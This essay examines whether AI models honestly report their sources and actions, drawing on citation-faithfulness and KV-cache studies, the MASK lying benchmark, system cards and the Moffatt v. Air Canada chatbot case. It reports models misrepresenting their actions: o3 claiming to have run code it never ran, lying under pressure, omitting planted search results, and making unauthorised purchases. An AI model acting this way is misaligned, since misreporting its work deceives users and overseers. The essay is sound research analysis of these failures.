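The standard account comes from a 1993 article by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay. They proposed that memories have no labels giving their source, so people have to infer it. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for judging whether something happened or was only imagined. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories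 of imagined events typically contain less perceptual detail and more traces of one's own thinking than memories of real events.

People also guess where they learned things. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that she must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. She can do this without remembering the newspaper. She will often be right, because left-wing papers do print such statements, but she will be wrong when a paper prints something out of character.

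A source report is a model's statement of where its answer came from. The wording alone doesn't show whether the report rests on some record of how the model produced the answer, an inference from the text in the context, or a guess.

### What a citation does and doesn't show

The most common source report is a citation. Suppose an assistant replies that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and cites the museum's website. We can ask whether the page gives that street, whether the model took the street from the page, and whether its report of having done so is truthful. Reading the page answers only the first question. A model with the address in its weights could write the answer, then find a page that agrees and cite it, so the citation would misstate where the answer came from even though the page supports it.

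*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for citing a document that didn't influence the model's statement. The paper counts a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on it. In its example, a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page contains the word "Berlin". Readers can easily catch that citation, but if the cited page had named the capital, they couldn't have told from the answer that the model hadn't used it. Up to 57 per cent of the citations tested were post-rationalized.

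The redundancy problem makes the causal condition hard to apply. If the weights and the page both give 53rd Street, asking the question again without the page can show that the model didn't need the page, but not that it didn't use it.

Wallat and colleagues therefore added words to documents instead of removing documents. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with better controls. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

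They measured the effect of planting by subtracting how often the model cites the passage without the planted words:

$$P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{no words planted}).$$

The subtraction can matter a great deal. In one version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model still cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, but without the planted words it did so in 100 per cent, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited.

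In the main version, the researchers planted the words in a passage the model had ignored. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, moved its citation to that passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 per cent on one based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model did no better. Their training had rewarded correct final answers, which don't depend on faithful citations. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so the training may have had a smaller benefit.

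The test shows how easily a few words shared with the answer can lead a model to cite a page. Few real pages contain a fragment of the model's own answer and nothing else relevant, so these percentages don't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test can also miss a model that answers from its weights and then carefully picks the page that best supports the answer, because the citation would stay on that page.

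### How a model produces a source report

One can also ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the model's reply. They gave four open models, two OLMo and two Qwen, a one-sentence document and a question, and told them to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew. After each answer, they asked the model whether its source was "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (the model's own). They used up to 155 facts, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols.

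| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge |

They considered three explanations for these reports:

1. The model rereads the document when someone asks about the source. If so, changing the document after the answer should change the report.
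2. The model compares its answer with what its weights encode. "Tokyo" doesn't fit, so it must have come from the document. If so, the same answer should always lead to the same report.
3. The model uses a trace that it left behind while answering. If so, replacing the trace should change the report, even if every word of the conversation stays the same.

The second explanation resembles the newspaper guess, and the third is closer to remembering.

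To tell them apart, the researchers edited the model's key-value cache. As a language model reads, it computes a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Because the model reads in order, the vectors for the question about France depend on the document that came before it. Two conversations can therefore contain the same question and answer but have different caches.

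In the first experiment, the model read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with the part for an irrelevant document, and asked where the answer had come from. None of the four models changed its report, although the models could quote the replacement document. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that named Paris never made it report "context" as its source. These results count against the idea that the model simply rereads the document when asked about its source.

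In the second experiment, they took two conversations in which the model had answered "Paris", once with a supporting document and once without. They copied the cache for the question and answer from one conversation into the other and left the document alone. Every report then matched the conversation that the cache came from, in all four models and in both directions. Copying a cache from a conversation of the same type changed nothing. Since the answer was "Paris" throughout, the model can't have been relying only on how well the answer fitted its weights. (Copying the cache for the question alone was less reliable. In the comparisons between false and irrelevant documents, it changed between 6.7 and 100 per cent of reports, depending on the model and direction.)

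The researchers then looked for the part of the cache responsible. At each layer they averaged the difference between the values in conversations with supporting documents and those with irrelevant ones. This gave a direction $d$, which they added to or subtracted from the values $V$ for the question and answer:

$$V'=V\pm\alpha d.$$

At $\alpha=1$, the size of the average difference, this changed fewer than half of the reports in every condition, and often none. At $\alpha=3$, it changed 98.9 to 100 per cent of them, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1 per cent.

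A shift three times the natural size could be forcing the result. The next test is more convincing because it used only differences that had occurred between real conversations. The researchers found the component of each key and value along the directions they had identified, then copied either that component or everything else from a donor conversation to a recipient. For example, if the direction is the first number in a two-number vector, the donor's vector is (5, 2) and the recipient's is (1, 3), copying only the component gives (5, 3), and copying everything else gives (1, 2). The table shows how often the report changed in the two smaller models.

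| What the researchers copied | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cache for the question and answer | 100% | 100% |
| Everything except the identified component | 1.1% | 0% |
| Everything except a control component of similar size | 100% | 94.7% |
| Only the identified component | 97.9% | 100% |

So these models seem to have something like a record of the source, spread over many layers and tokens. According to the 1993 account, human memories don't have source labels, and the record in the models may not be a label either. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether it represents that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. A student who answers from memory with the right textbook open might later say she got the answer from the book, because she remembers it being there.

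Their attempts to separate the two were inconclusive. In one, they kept the document about Tokyo and changed the instructions, so that the model relied on the document in one conversation and its memory in the other. The resulting direction also changed the model's reports, but the answers in the two conversations were different, so the direction may have captured the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris". In another, they applied the original direction while the model was still answering. Steering towards memory switched 71 per cent of OLMo's answers and 51 per cent of Qwen's from the document's answer to the remembered one. This shows the direction affects which source a model uses, but steering might do this by making the model process the question as if it had no relevant document.

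The study doesn't measure how often source reports are true. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model gave the expected answer and report, and the expected report depended on the type of document. When the document stated that the capital was Paris, the expected report was "context", although the model could have answered from its weights. The source question had only two possible replies, so a model couldn't answer "both" or "I don't know". Editing the document and transplanting the cache gave nearly the same results with Wikipedia paragraphs, but the researchers tested only one wording of the source question.

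### Looking for memory in the internal states

If a model's own report isn't reliable enough, perhaps researchers can find the source without asking. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, run a model twice, once with a document and once without, and compare its hidden states, the vectors inside the network. For the state at layer $\ell$ with the document, $h_\ell^{c}$, and without it, $h_\ell^{0}$, they calculate

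$$\langle h_\ell^{c}-h_\ell^{0},\,v_\ell\rangle,$$

which is how far the document moved the state along a chosen direction $v_\ell$. The idea is that a document the model saw in training should move it differently from a new one.

A simple classifier then uses these numbers to guess whether the document was in the training data. The experiment tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 250 Wikipedia passages each. Half the passages were from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen, and half were from after February 2018, which the benchmark treats as unseen. Given one passage of each kind, the classifier ranked the older one as more likely to be training data between 71 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50 per cent, and methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the text managed 55 to 60. Adding information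 about the model's outputs made almost no difference, so nearly all the signal came from inside the model.

Yu and colleagues state that their method can't certify the source of any single answer. It detects whether a model has probably seen a document before, but a model that has seen a document can still answer from the copy it is given. A model can also answer from memory when the document is new, because its training data may have contained the same fact in another text. Similarly, even if Inga read a museum guide years ago, she may have answered from the copy in her hand this morning rather than from memory.

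It is also unclear how well the method detects even prior exposure. The older and newer passages differ in date as well as in whether the models had seen them, so the classifier may partly detect that a passage describes something recent. Matching the passages by topic left most of the signal in place, but passages on the same topic can still differ in date. The method also worked on a set of books, but it did no better than chance on another set of Wikipedia texts. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the way that set mixes whether a text was in the training data with where the text came from. Until someone tests the method on answers whose source is known, it supports the claim that models process familiar text differently more strongly than the claim that they relied on memory.

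### Telling its own words from the user's

An assistant also has to know which parts of a conversation it wrote. If it guesses that Alice is a vegetarian and later mistakes the guess for something she told it, it may save the guess in its notes as a fact. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested this ability in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), using a task from human psychology. In some trials the user supplied a pair of words and the model had to repeat the second. In others the user supplied only the first word and the model made up the second. The model then had to judge whether the second word had come from outside or from itself. They ran the task on four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models.

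When the question came immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. Their accuracy on the user's words ranged from 100 per cent down to 47.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. Some of these mistakes began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of repeating the user's. The right answer is unclear in that case, since the word in the reply was the model's own.

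In the second experiment, the model worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. Without feedback, it was now right about 76.3 per cent of the user's words and only 38.5 per cent of its own. This apparent reversal is probably mostly bias, because a model that attributes nearly every word to the user will score well on the user's words and badly on its own, even if it can't tell them apart. The average of the two scores is about 57 per cent, not far above chance. The researchers found that, without feedback, most of the models had almost no ability to tell the two sources apart, although Llama 3.3 did clearly better.

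Telling the models whether they were right brought the two scores almost level, at 56.5 and 56.7 per cent, but the smallest Gemma model began to give the wrong answer more often than the right one. With the shorter block, Llama 3.3 became better at identifying sources, but it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

People make the first of these mistakes too, often reporting that they heard a word they had only imagined. But unlike a person, a model has the transcript in its context, as long as the conversation fits. The researchers left the context length at the software's default, so the longest conversations may not have fitted in full. The words were also arbitrary, which makes them easier to confuse than a remark about someone's diet. Still, an assistant that records who said each thing at the time won't have to work it out later.

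### Code that never ran

Models can also report actions they never took. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported on its tests of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly claimed to have run some. In one conversation it gave the user a large number and claimed to have used a program to check that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

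OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests and risks, counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's answers and 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. This suggests an improvement, but the category includes much more than invented tool use, and the figures depend on how well the monitor detects deception.

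Researchers at Anthropic would count o3's claims as lies if o3 believed they were false. Someone who confabulates, by contrast, gives a false account of what she did or why, but believes it. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality. Someone who guesses doesn't need to believe what she says, but her guess becomes misleading when she presents it as something she remembers.

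Some of o3's false reports look like confabulation. Transluce noted that the software discarded the model's reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, o3 had to reconstruct what had happened from its earlier answer. A program is a plausible source for a large prime, as a left-wing newspaper is for a left-wing opinion. But the missing reasoning doesn't explain why o3 claimed in its first answer to have run a program, or why it didn't admit that it had no record.

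A model's written reasoning can provide evidence of a lie. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for the result of some code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when such requests are difficult, the reasoning often reveals intentional deception. If a model writes in its reasoning that it can't carry out the steps and then tells the user that it did, confabulation is a poor explanation, because the correct account was in its context. This evidence isn't conclusive, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer. But it is much better than the false report alone, which would look the same whether the model was lying or confabulating.

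The cache experiments provide a clear case of a false report that isn't a lie. After the researchers changed the cache, a model that had copied "Tokyo" from a document reported that the answer came from its own knowledge. If the model based its report on the altered trace, it made an honest mistake, as Inga would if someone had tampered with her memory. Even if it could have worked out where "Tokyo" came from because the document was still in the context, failing to check would be careless rather than dishonest.

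The difference affects the remedy. If o3 lied about its code, OpenAI needs to train it not to. If it confabulated, training it to be sincere might do little, because it already believed what it wrote. It would help more to keep the earlier reasoning available to the model, or to train it to admit when it has no record of what it did.

### Is a log a better source report?

The harness, the code around the model, runs every tool, so it can log each call with its inputs and result. A log with no entry for a program would have shown that o3's claims to have run one were false. For questions such as whether a search took place, when, and which pages it returned, a good log is better evidence than the model's account, because the log records events as they happen and the model produces its account afterwards.

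But a log has the same limitation as the student's open textbook. It can show that the museum's page was in the context, but not that the model took the address from it. To find that out, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the street on the page and asking again. A log is stronger evidence of use when the weights are very unlikely to have supplied the answer. That was true of Digital Andy's answer about Clark's cat, but not of its answer about wideware.

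Logs can also be incomplete or too long to read. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The records missed a small part of the relevant activity. They also included more than a thousand very long transcripts, so for much of the analysis METR had to rely on reports of the logs from AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

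For an ordinary answer, the deployed system could show the user the relevant entries directly, such as "no code was run" or a list of the pages it opened. It could also attach a source to each saved note, a kind of label that human memories lack. The note about Max would then record that Alice mentioned him in a conversation in March. The software should copy the speaker's name from the transcript, because if the model fills it in from memory, it may record its own guess as Alice's words.

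## Judging the honesty of the bare model and of the deployed system

Whether an answer is honest depends on what the speaker believed, so even a complete log of what an assistant searched for and read wouldn't show whether its answer was honest. Anyone who tests for honesty has to decide whether to count the belief of the bare model, of the model with the retrieved pages in its context, or of the deployed system. Many well-known scores don't require this choice because they measure factuality instead.

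### Answering from memory, with search and from a document

In December 2025 Google and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, released a set of four tests called FACTS. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tests score the same model under different conditions. One test uses questions about images, and the other three work as follows.

- **Memory:** The model answers 2,104 short questions without tools, such as who played harmonica on the theme of the television series *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models probably met the facts in training.
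- **Search:** The model answers 1,884 questions with a search engine, which is the same one for every model. Most of the questions require several facts. One asks for the earliest film by the writer who created *The Sopranos*.
- **Document:** The model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens, with instructions to use nothing else, and writes a long answer such as a summary. The answer counts as accurate only if the text supports every claim in it that needs support, and if it properly addresses the request.

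The table gives the percentage of accurate answers for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Memory | Search | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.4 points higher on the search test than on the memory test, and GPT-5 mini scored 51.9 points higher, but these gaps don't measure how much search helped because the two tests use different questions. For the memory test, the researchers kept only questions that five other models had all answered wrongly without tools. For the search test, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro would probably score far below its memory-test score of 76.4 per cent on the search questions, in which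 case the real gain from search is much larger than 7.4 points.

Measuring the gain from search requires asking the same questions with search on and off. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues report one such comparison, on questions that replace a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. The Gemini models available at the time scored 30 per cent without search and 38 per cent with it. The small gain suggests that those models were poor at using what they found, but we can infer little from it about newer models.

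The document scores are also less exact than they look, because the two language models that judge the answers agreed with human raters only 76 and 72 per cent of the time on a sample of 320. All the models in the table date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

None of these scores measures honesty. An assistant that copies a misprinted address from a page can pass the document test, although the same answer would be wrong in the other two. The scores don't show whether the assistant believed the address.

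The share of questions a model declines is a little more informative. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 per cent of the memory questions, so it gave wrong answers to only about 16 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4 per cent and was wrong on about 22 per cent. GPT-5 mini answered far fewer questions correctly, but it also asserted slightly fewer falsehoods, which is better by the knowledge norm of assertion. However, a model can state a falsehood sincerely, so these figures don't show how often either model lied.

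### Comparing assertions with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the American poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. (It was 11.4 per cent.)

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. It might ask for a press statement that would be more persuasive if the facts were different.
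2. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition neutrally, three times. If the question is a yes-or-no one, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model works out what each reply commits the first model to, and a program compares the results.

If $S$ is the statement under pressure and $B$ is the belief, the model lies when both are definite and $S\neq B$. Its honesty score is

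$$1-P(\text{lie}).$$

Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more often, so measuring accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring honesty.

The score can also mislead, because an evasive reply, or the lack of a consistent belief, counts as not lying. A model that believes very little has few opportunities to lie, so it can score well. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, lied least often, in 13.1 per cent of the examples, which gives it a score of 86.9. But it was openly honest in only 13.9 per cent and got only 23.0 per cent of the facts right.

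Newer models seem to score higher on MASK. The 92% in the title of *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) appears to be that model's MASK score, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4. According to the article, Anthropic scores other failures separately, such as pretending to have a tool or inventing the contents of a file. A high MASK score doesn't rule out these failures, which are common ways for an assistant with tools to mislead people. Another separate measure is how often a model rejects a false premise in a user's question. Claude Mythos Preview did so 80.0 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 76.0 per cent, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

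### What counts as a belief when the model has tools

MASK normally elicits beliefs without giving the model any documents. Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that claim to present new evidence, since these might change what the model believes. But in one of their six groups of examples, the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers don't ask for the model's belief in these examples, because they assume it believes the facts in its context.

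That is reasonable when a company briefs a model about its own product, but less so for search results, which may include jokes and hoaxes. Ignoring the context also leads to wrong verdicts. A model whose weights store Francis as Pope might read an article about Leo XIV becoming Pope. If it accepts the article and answers "Leo", comparing its answer with the bare model's belief would wrongly count it as a lie. If it accepts the article but answers "Francis" to please the user, the same comparison would wrongly count the answer as honest.

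The tester should instead elicit the belief with the same documents in the context. If $d$ stands for everything the model has retrieved, an assistant with tools lies when

$$S(d,\text{pressure})\neq B(d,\text{no pressure}).$$

The tester could copy the context just before the model answers, delete the pressure from the copy and ask the model a neutral question. The model shouldn't be able to search during this test, because a new search might return different pages. This method fails if the pressure is in a retrieved page, since deleting the pressure would also change the evidence. By this definition, ChatGPT didn't lie when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, because no report of it was in the model's context.

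Ren and colleagues checked their method by asking GPT-4o, after it had replied under pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of the cases they compared. Asking afterwards usefully keeps the original context. But a model's later account of its own answer can be wrong, just as its reports of its sources can be, so copying the context beforehand is safer.

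MASK also doesn't test for lies of omission, which are a particular problem when a model can read pages that its user can't see. In a test described in *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025), Anthropic planted false search results and told the model that the user wouldn't see them. The model sometimes left out what it had found about Anthropic. If it believed the results, it was hiding something from the user. If it suspected they were false, leaving them out might have been caution, though it could still have told the user about them. A tester who checked only whether the model's statements were true would miss both possibilities.

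OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simpler test of honesty about tools. OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. The model failed if its final message didn't mention that it couldn't search. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A model can fail even if every fact in its answer is correct, because the user may assume it looked them up.

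OpenAI ran this test without the developer prompt that its own products use to discourage such deception. The result therefore describes the model better than it describes ChatGPT, where the failure may be rarer. Another company could build a product on the same model without that prompt.

### A chatbot that contradicted the airline's website

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canadian tribunal member Christopher Rivers had to decide who was responsible for a wrong answer that the airline's chatbot gave a customer. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website, which stated that the policy didn't apply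 after travel.

Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

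The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the policy page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers did not have to decide what the chatbot believed or whether anyone had lied. Negligence is therefore easier to apply to such systems than dishonesty, but the case is weak evidence about what either the chatbot or the airline believed.

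The decision carries limited legal weight. Lerners, a law firm, notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court. Steve Hedley, in an email exchange headed by Paul Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the decision analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal the relevant part of them, so a better-prepared defence might have changed the outcome.

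The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a small step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller than it looks, because the chatbot may itself have been a pre-programmed tool and not a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked.

The Munich court's 2026 injunction treated AI Overviews as Google's own content, and it deals more directly than Moffatt's case with text that nobody wrote in advance. It also goes further, because Moffatt's case concerned a company's statement about its own policy, while Google was making claims about other businesses. Neither ruling implies that a model can lie.

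### Four ways to mislead a passenger

Nobody explained how Air Canada's chatbot went wrong, so we will consider several imagined versions of the case. In each, an airline runs a chatbot that uses a language model and fetches pages from the airline's website. The verdicts assume that the model can have beliefs, and that these include what it has accepted from its context.

| What happens | The model is | The deployed system is | The airline is |
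|---|---|---|---|
| The model faithfully relays a false page | Mistaken | Mistaken | Negligent if it should have corrected the page |
| The model overrides a true page from memory | Mistaken, or dishonest if it had accepted the page | Mistaken, or dishonest through the model | Negligent if reasonable testing would have exposed the problem |
| Another component alters or withholds information | Honest | Misleading | Dishonest if it did this to deceive, negligent if it was careless |
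| Every part works as designed, but the passenger is misled | Honest | Misleading | Negligent if it should have foreseen the problem |

Suppose the airline's bereavement page wrongly says that claims are allowed after travel, and the chatbot repeats this. The model has made an honest mistake, and it would pass the FACTS document test. The airline wrote the page and should normally have got its own policy right. It would have a better excuse if the error were on another company's page, such as one about visa rules. If the airline had published the false policy to sell tickets, the airline would be dishonest, even though the model repeated the policy sincerely.

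Now suppose the page is right, but the model answers from its weights, which encode an old policy or another airline's. If it never accepted what the page says, it is mistaken, and perhaps careless, but it isn't lying. If it adds "according to our bereavement page", it also misreports its source. The reply is a lie only if the model accepted what the page says and then asserted the opposite, perhaps because its instructions encouraged it to sell tickets.

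The deployed system is harder to judge. If it believes everything on the airline's website, it asserted the opposite of what it believed and seems to have lied. Ordinary retrieval failures would then count as lies. Air Canada's website contained the right policy while its chatbot stated the wrong one, and the tribunal treated this as carelessness. This is another reason not to count every page a system can access among its beliefs.

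Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* suggests a narrower boundary that helps with this problem. For a given answer, the system would include the model, its tool calls and at least the pages it accessed, but not the whole Internet. A bereavement page that the chatbot never opened would then be outside the system. Rivers drew the boundary around the entire website, which made sense for his different purpose of deciding who was responsible for the information.

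Suppose the software cuts each page after 300 words, and the sentence excluding claims after travel is lost because it comes at the end. The model relays what it received, so a test of its honesty would find nothing wrong. The test would also find nothing wrong if the model wrote a correct warning and a filter removed it before the passenger saw the reply, although the passenger would then read something different from what the model asserted.

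Whether the airline is dishonest depends on why the software does this. If an engineer chose the limit to save money and never checked its effects, the airline is negligent. If a manager asked for a filter that removes warnings about refunds, the airline is dishonest, and it can't defend itself by showing that the model is honest. If the manager had instead put the instruction in the system prompt, a model that knew the warning was true and misled the passenger about it would share in the deception.

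**No faulty part.** Finally, suppose one page states that passengers have 90 days to send in their documents, and another states that they must apply before they travel. A passenger asks how long she has. The software fetches the first page because it is the closest match, and the model tells her 90 days. She flies home, applies a week later and gets nothing, even though the page was correct, the search result was relevant and the model reported it accurately.

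It would be wrong to accuse any part of dishonesty. The system had access to both rules but didn't combine them, much like a company whose departments each know part of what matters. The airline is negligent if it could have discovered the problem by asking the chatbot a few ordinary questions, but not if the problem arose from a combination that nobody could reasonably have expected. Its position changes once a passenger complains. If the airline then understood the problem but left the chatbot unchanged because the confusion sold tickets, it would be deceiving later passengers, even though every sentence the chatbot gave them was true.

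### Which one to test

One reason to test the bare model is that developers can train it. If it lies under pressure, its developer can change the weights, and every product that uses the new version may benefit. Testing models under the same conditions also makes them comparable. FACTS gives them all the same search engine because a high score might otherwise only reflect a better search engine. Trott similarly points out that people who credit a model with the arithmetic it does with a calculator may expect it to be good at arithmetic without one.

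A test of the model alone can also reveal risks that don't show up in a particular product. Ren and colleagues used prompts that told two older Llama models to be honest, and the models' honesty scores rose by 12.2 and 8.8 points. A company that left out the instruction would lose that improvement, so buyers need to know how the model behaves without the instruction.

The main reason to test the deployed system is that users rely on it. Moffatt asked a website for advice, and a good score for one of its components would not have helped them. A test of the model alone can also fail to detect the altered page and the missing warning.

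The other parts of a system can greatly change how a model behaves, even when its weights stay the same. OpenAI tested models on workplace tasks with and without a policy that tells them when to get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Unauthorised transactions are failures of caution, not honesty, but the result shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on its instructions. Ability scores can also depend on the harness. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 63 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99 per cent with another.

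The results of a system test may no longer apply once the company changes its prompt, search engine or filters, which it can do overnight. Outsiders usually can't see these parts, so they can't tell whether a false answer came from the model's weights, a retrieved page or a filter. "Honesty" is also a questionable name for what such a test measures, because a deployed system can mislead people without containing anything that believes the opposite of what it asserts.

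It is best to test both the model and the deployed system, but for different things. Comparing assertions with beliefs suits the model together with its context, because that is where testers can most plausibly elicit a belief. For the deployed system, it is more useful to measure how often it leaves users with a false impression, whatever the cause. These tests alone cannot establish whether the company was dishonest or negligent, because that depends on what its staff knew, what they intended and what they could reasonably have checked.

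Testing both the bare model and the deployed system also helps to locate a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline asks its chatbot 200 questions about fares and 160 of the answers are right. It then gives the model the same questions with the correct pages in the context, and 196 are right. Most of the errors must come from the search, the filters or the way the software prepares the pages, so buying a more honest model would do little for passengers. If the model had got only 160 right in the second test, the airline would have reason to investigate the model first. It could then ask neutral questions in copies of the same contexts to find out whether the model had misunderstood the pages or had understood them and stated something else.
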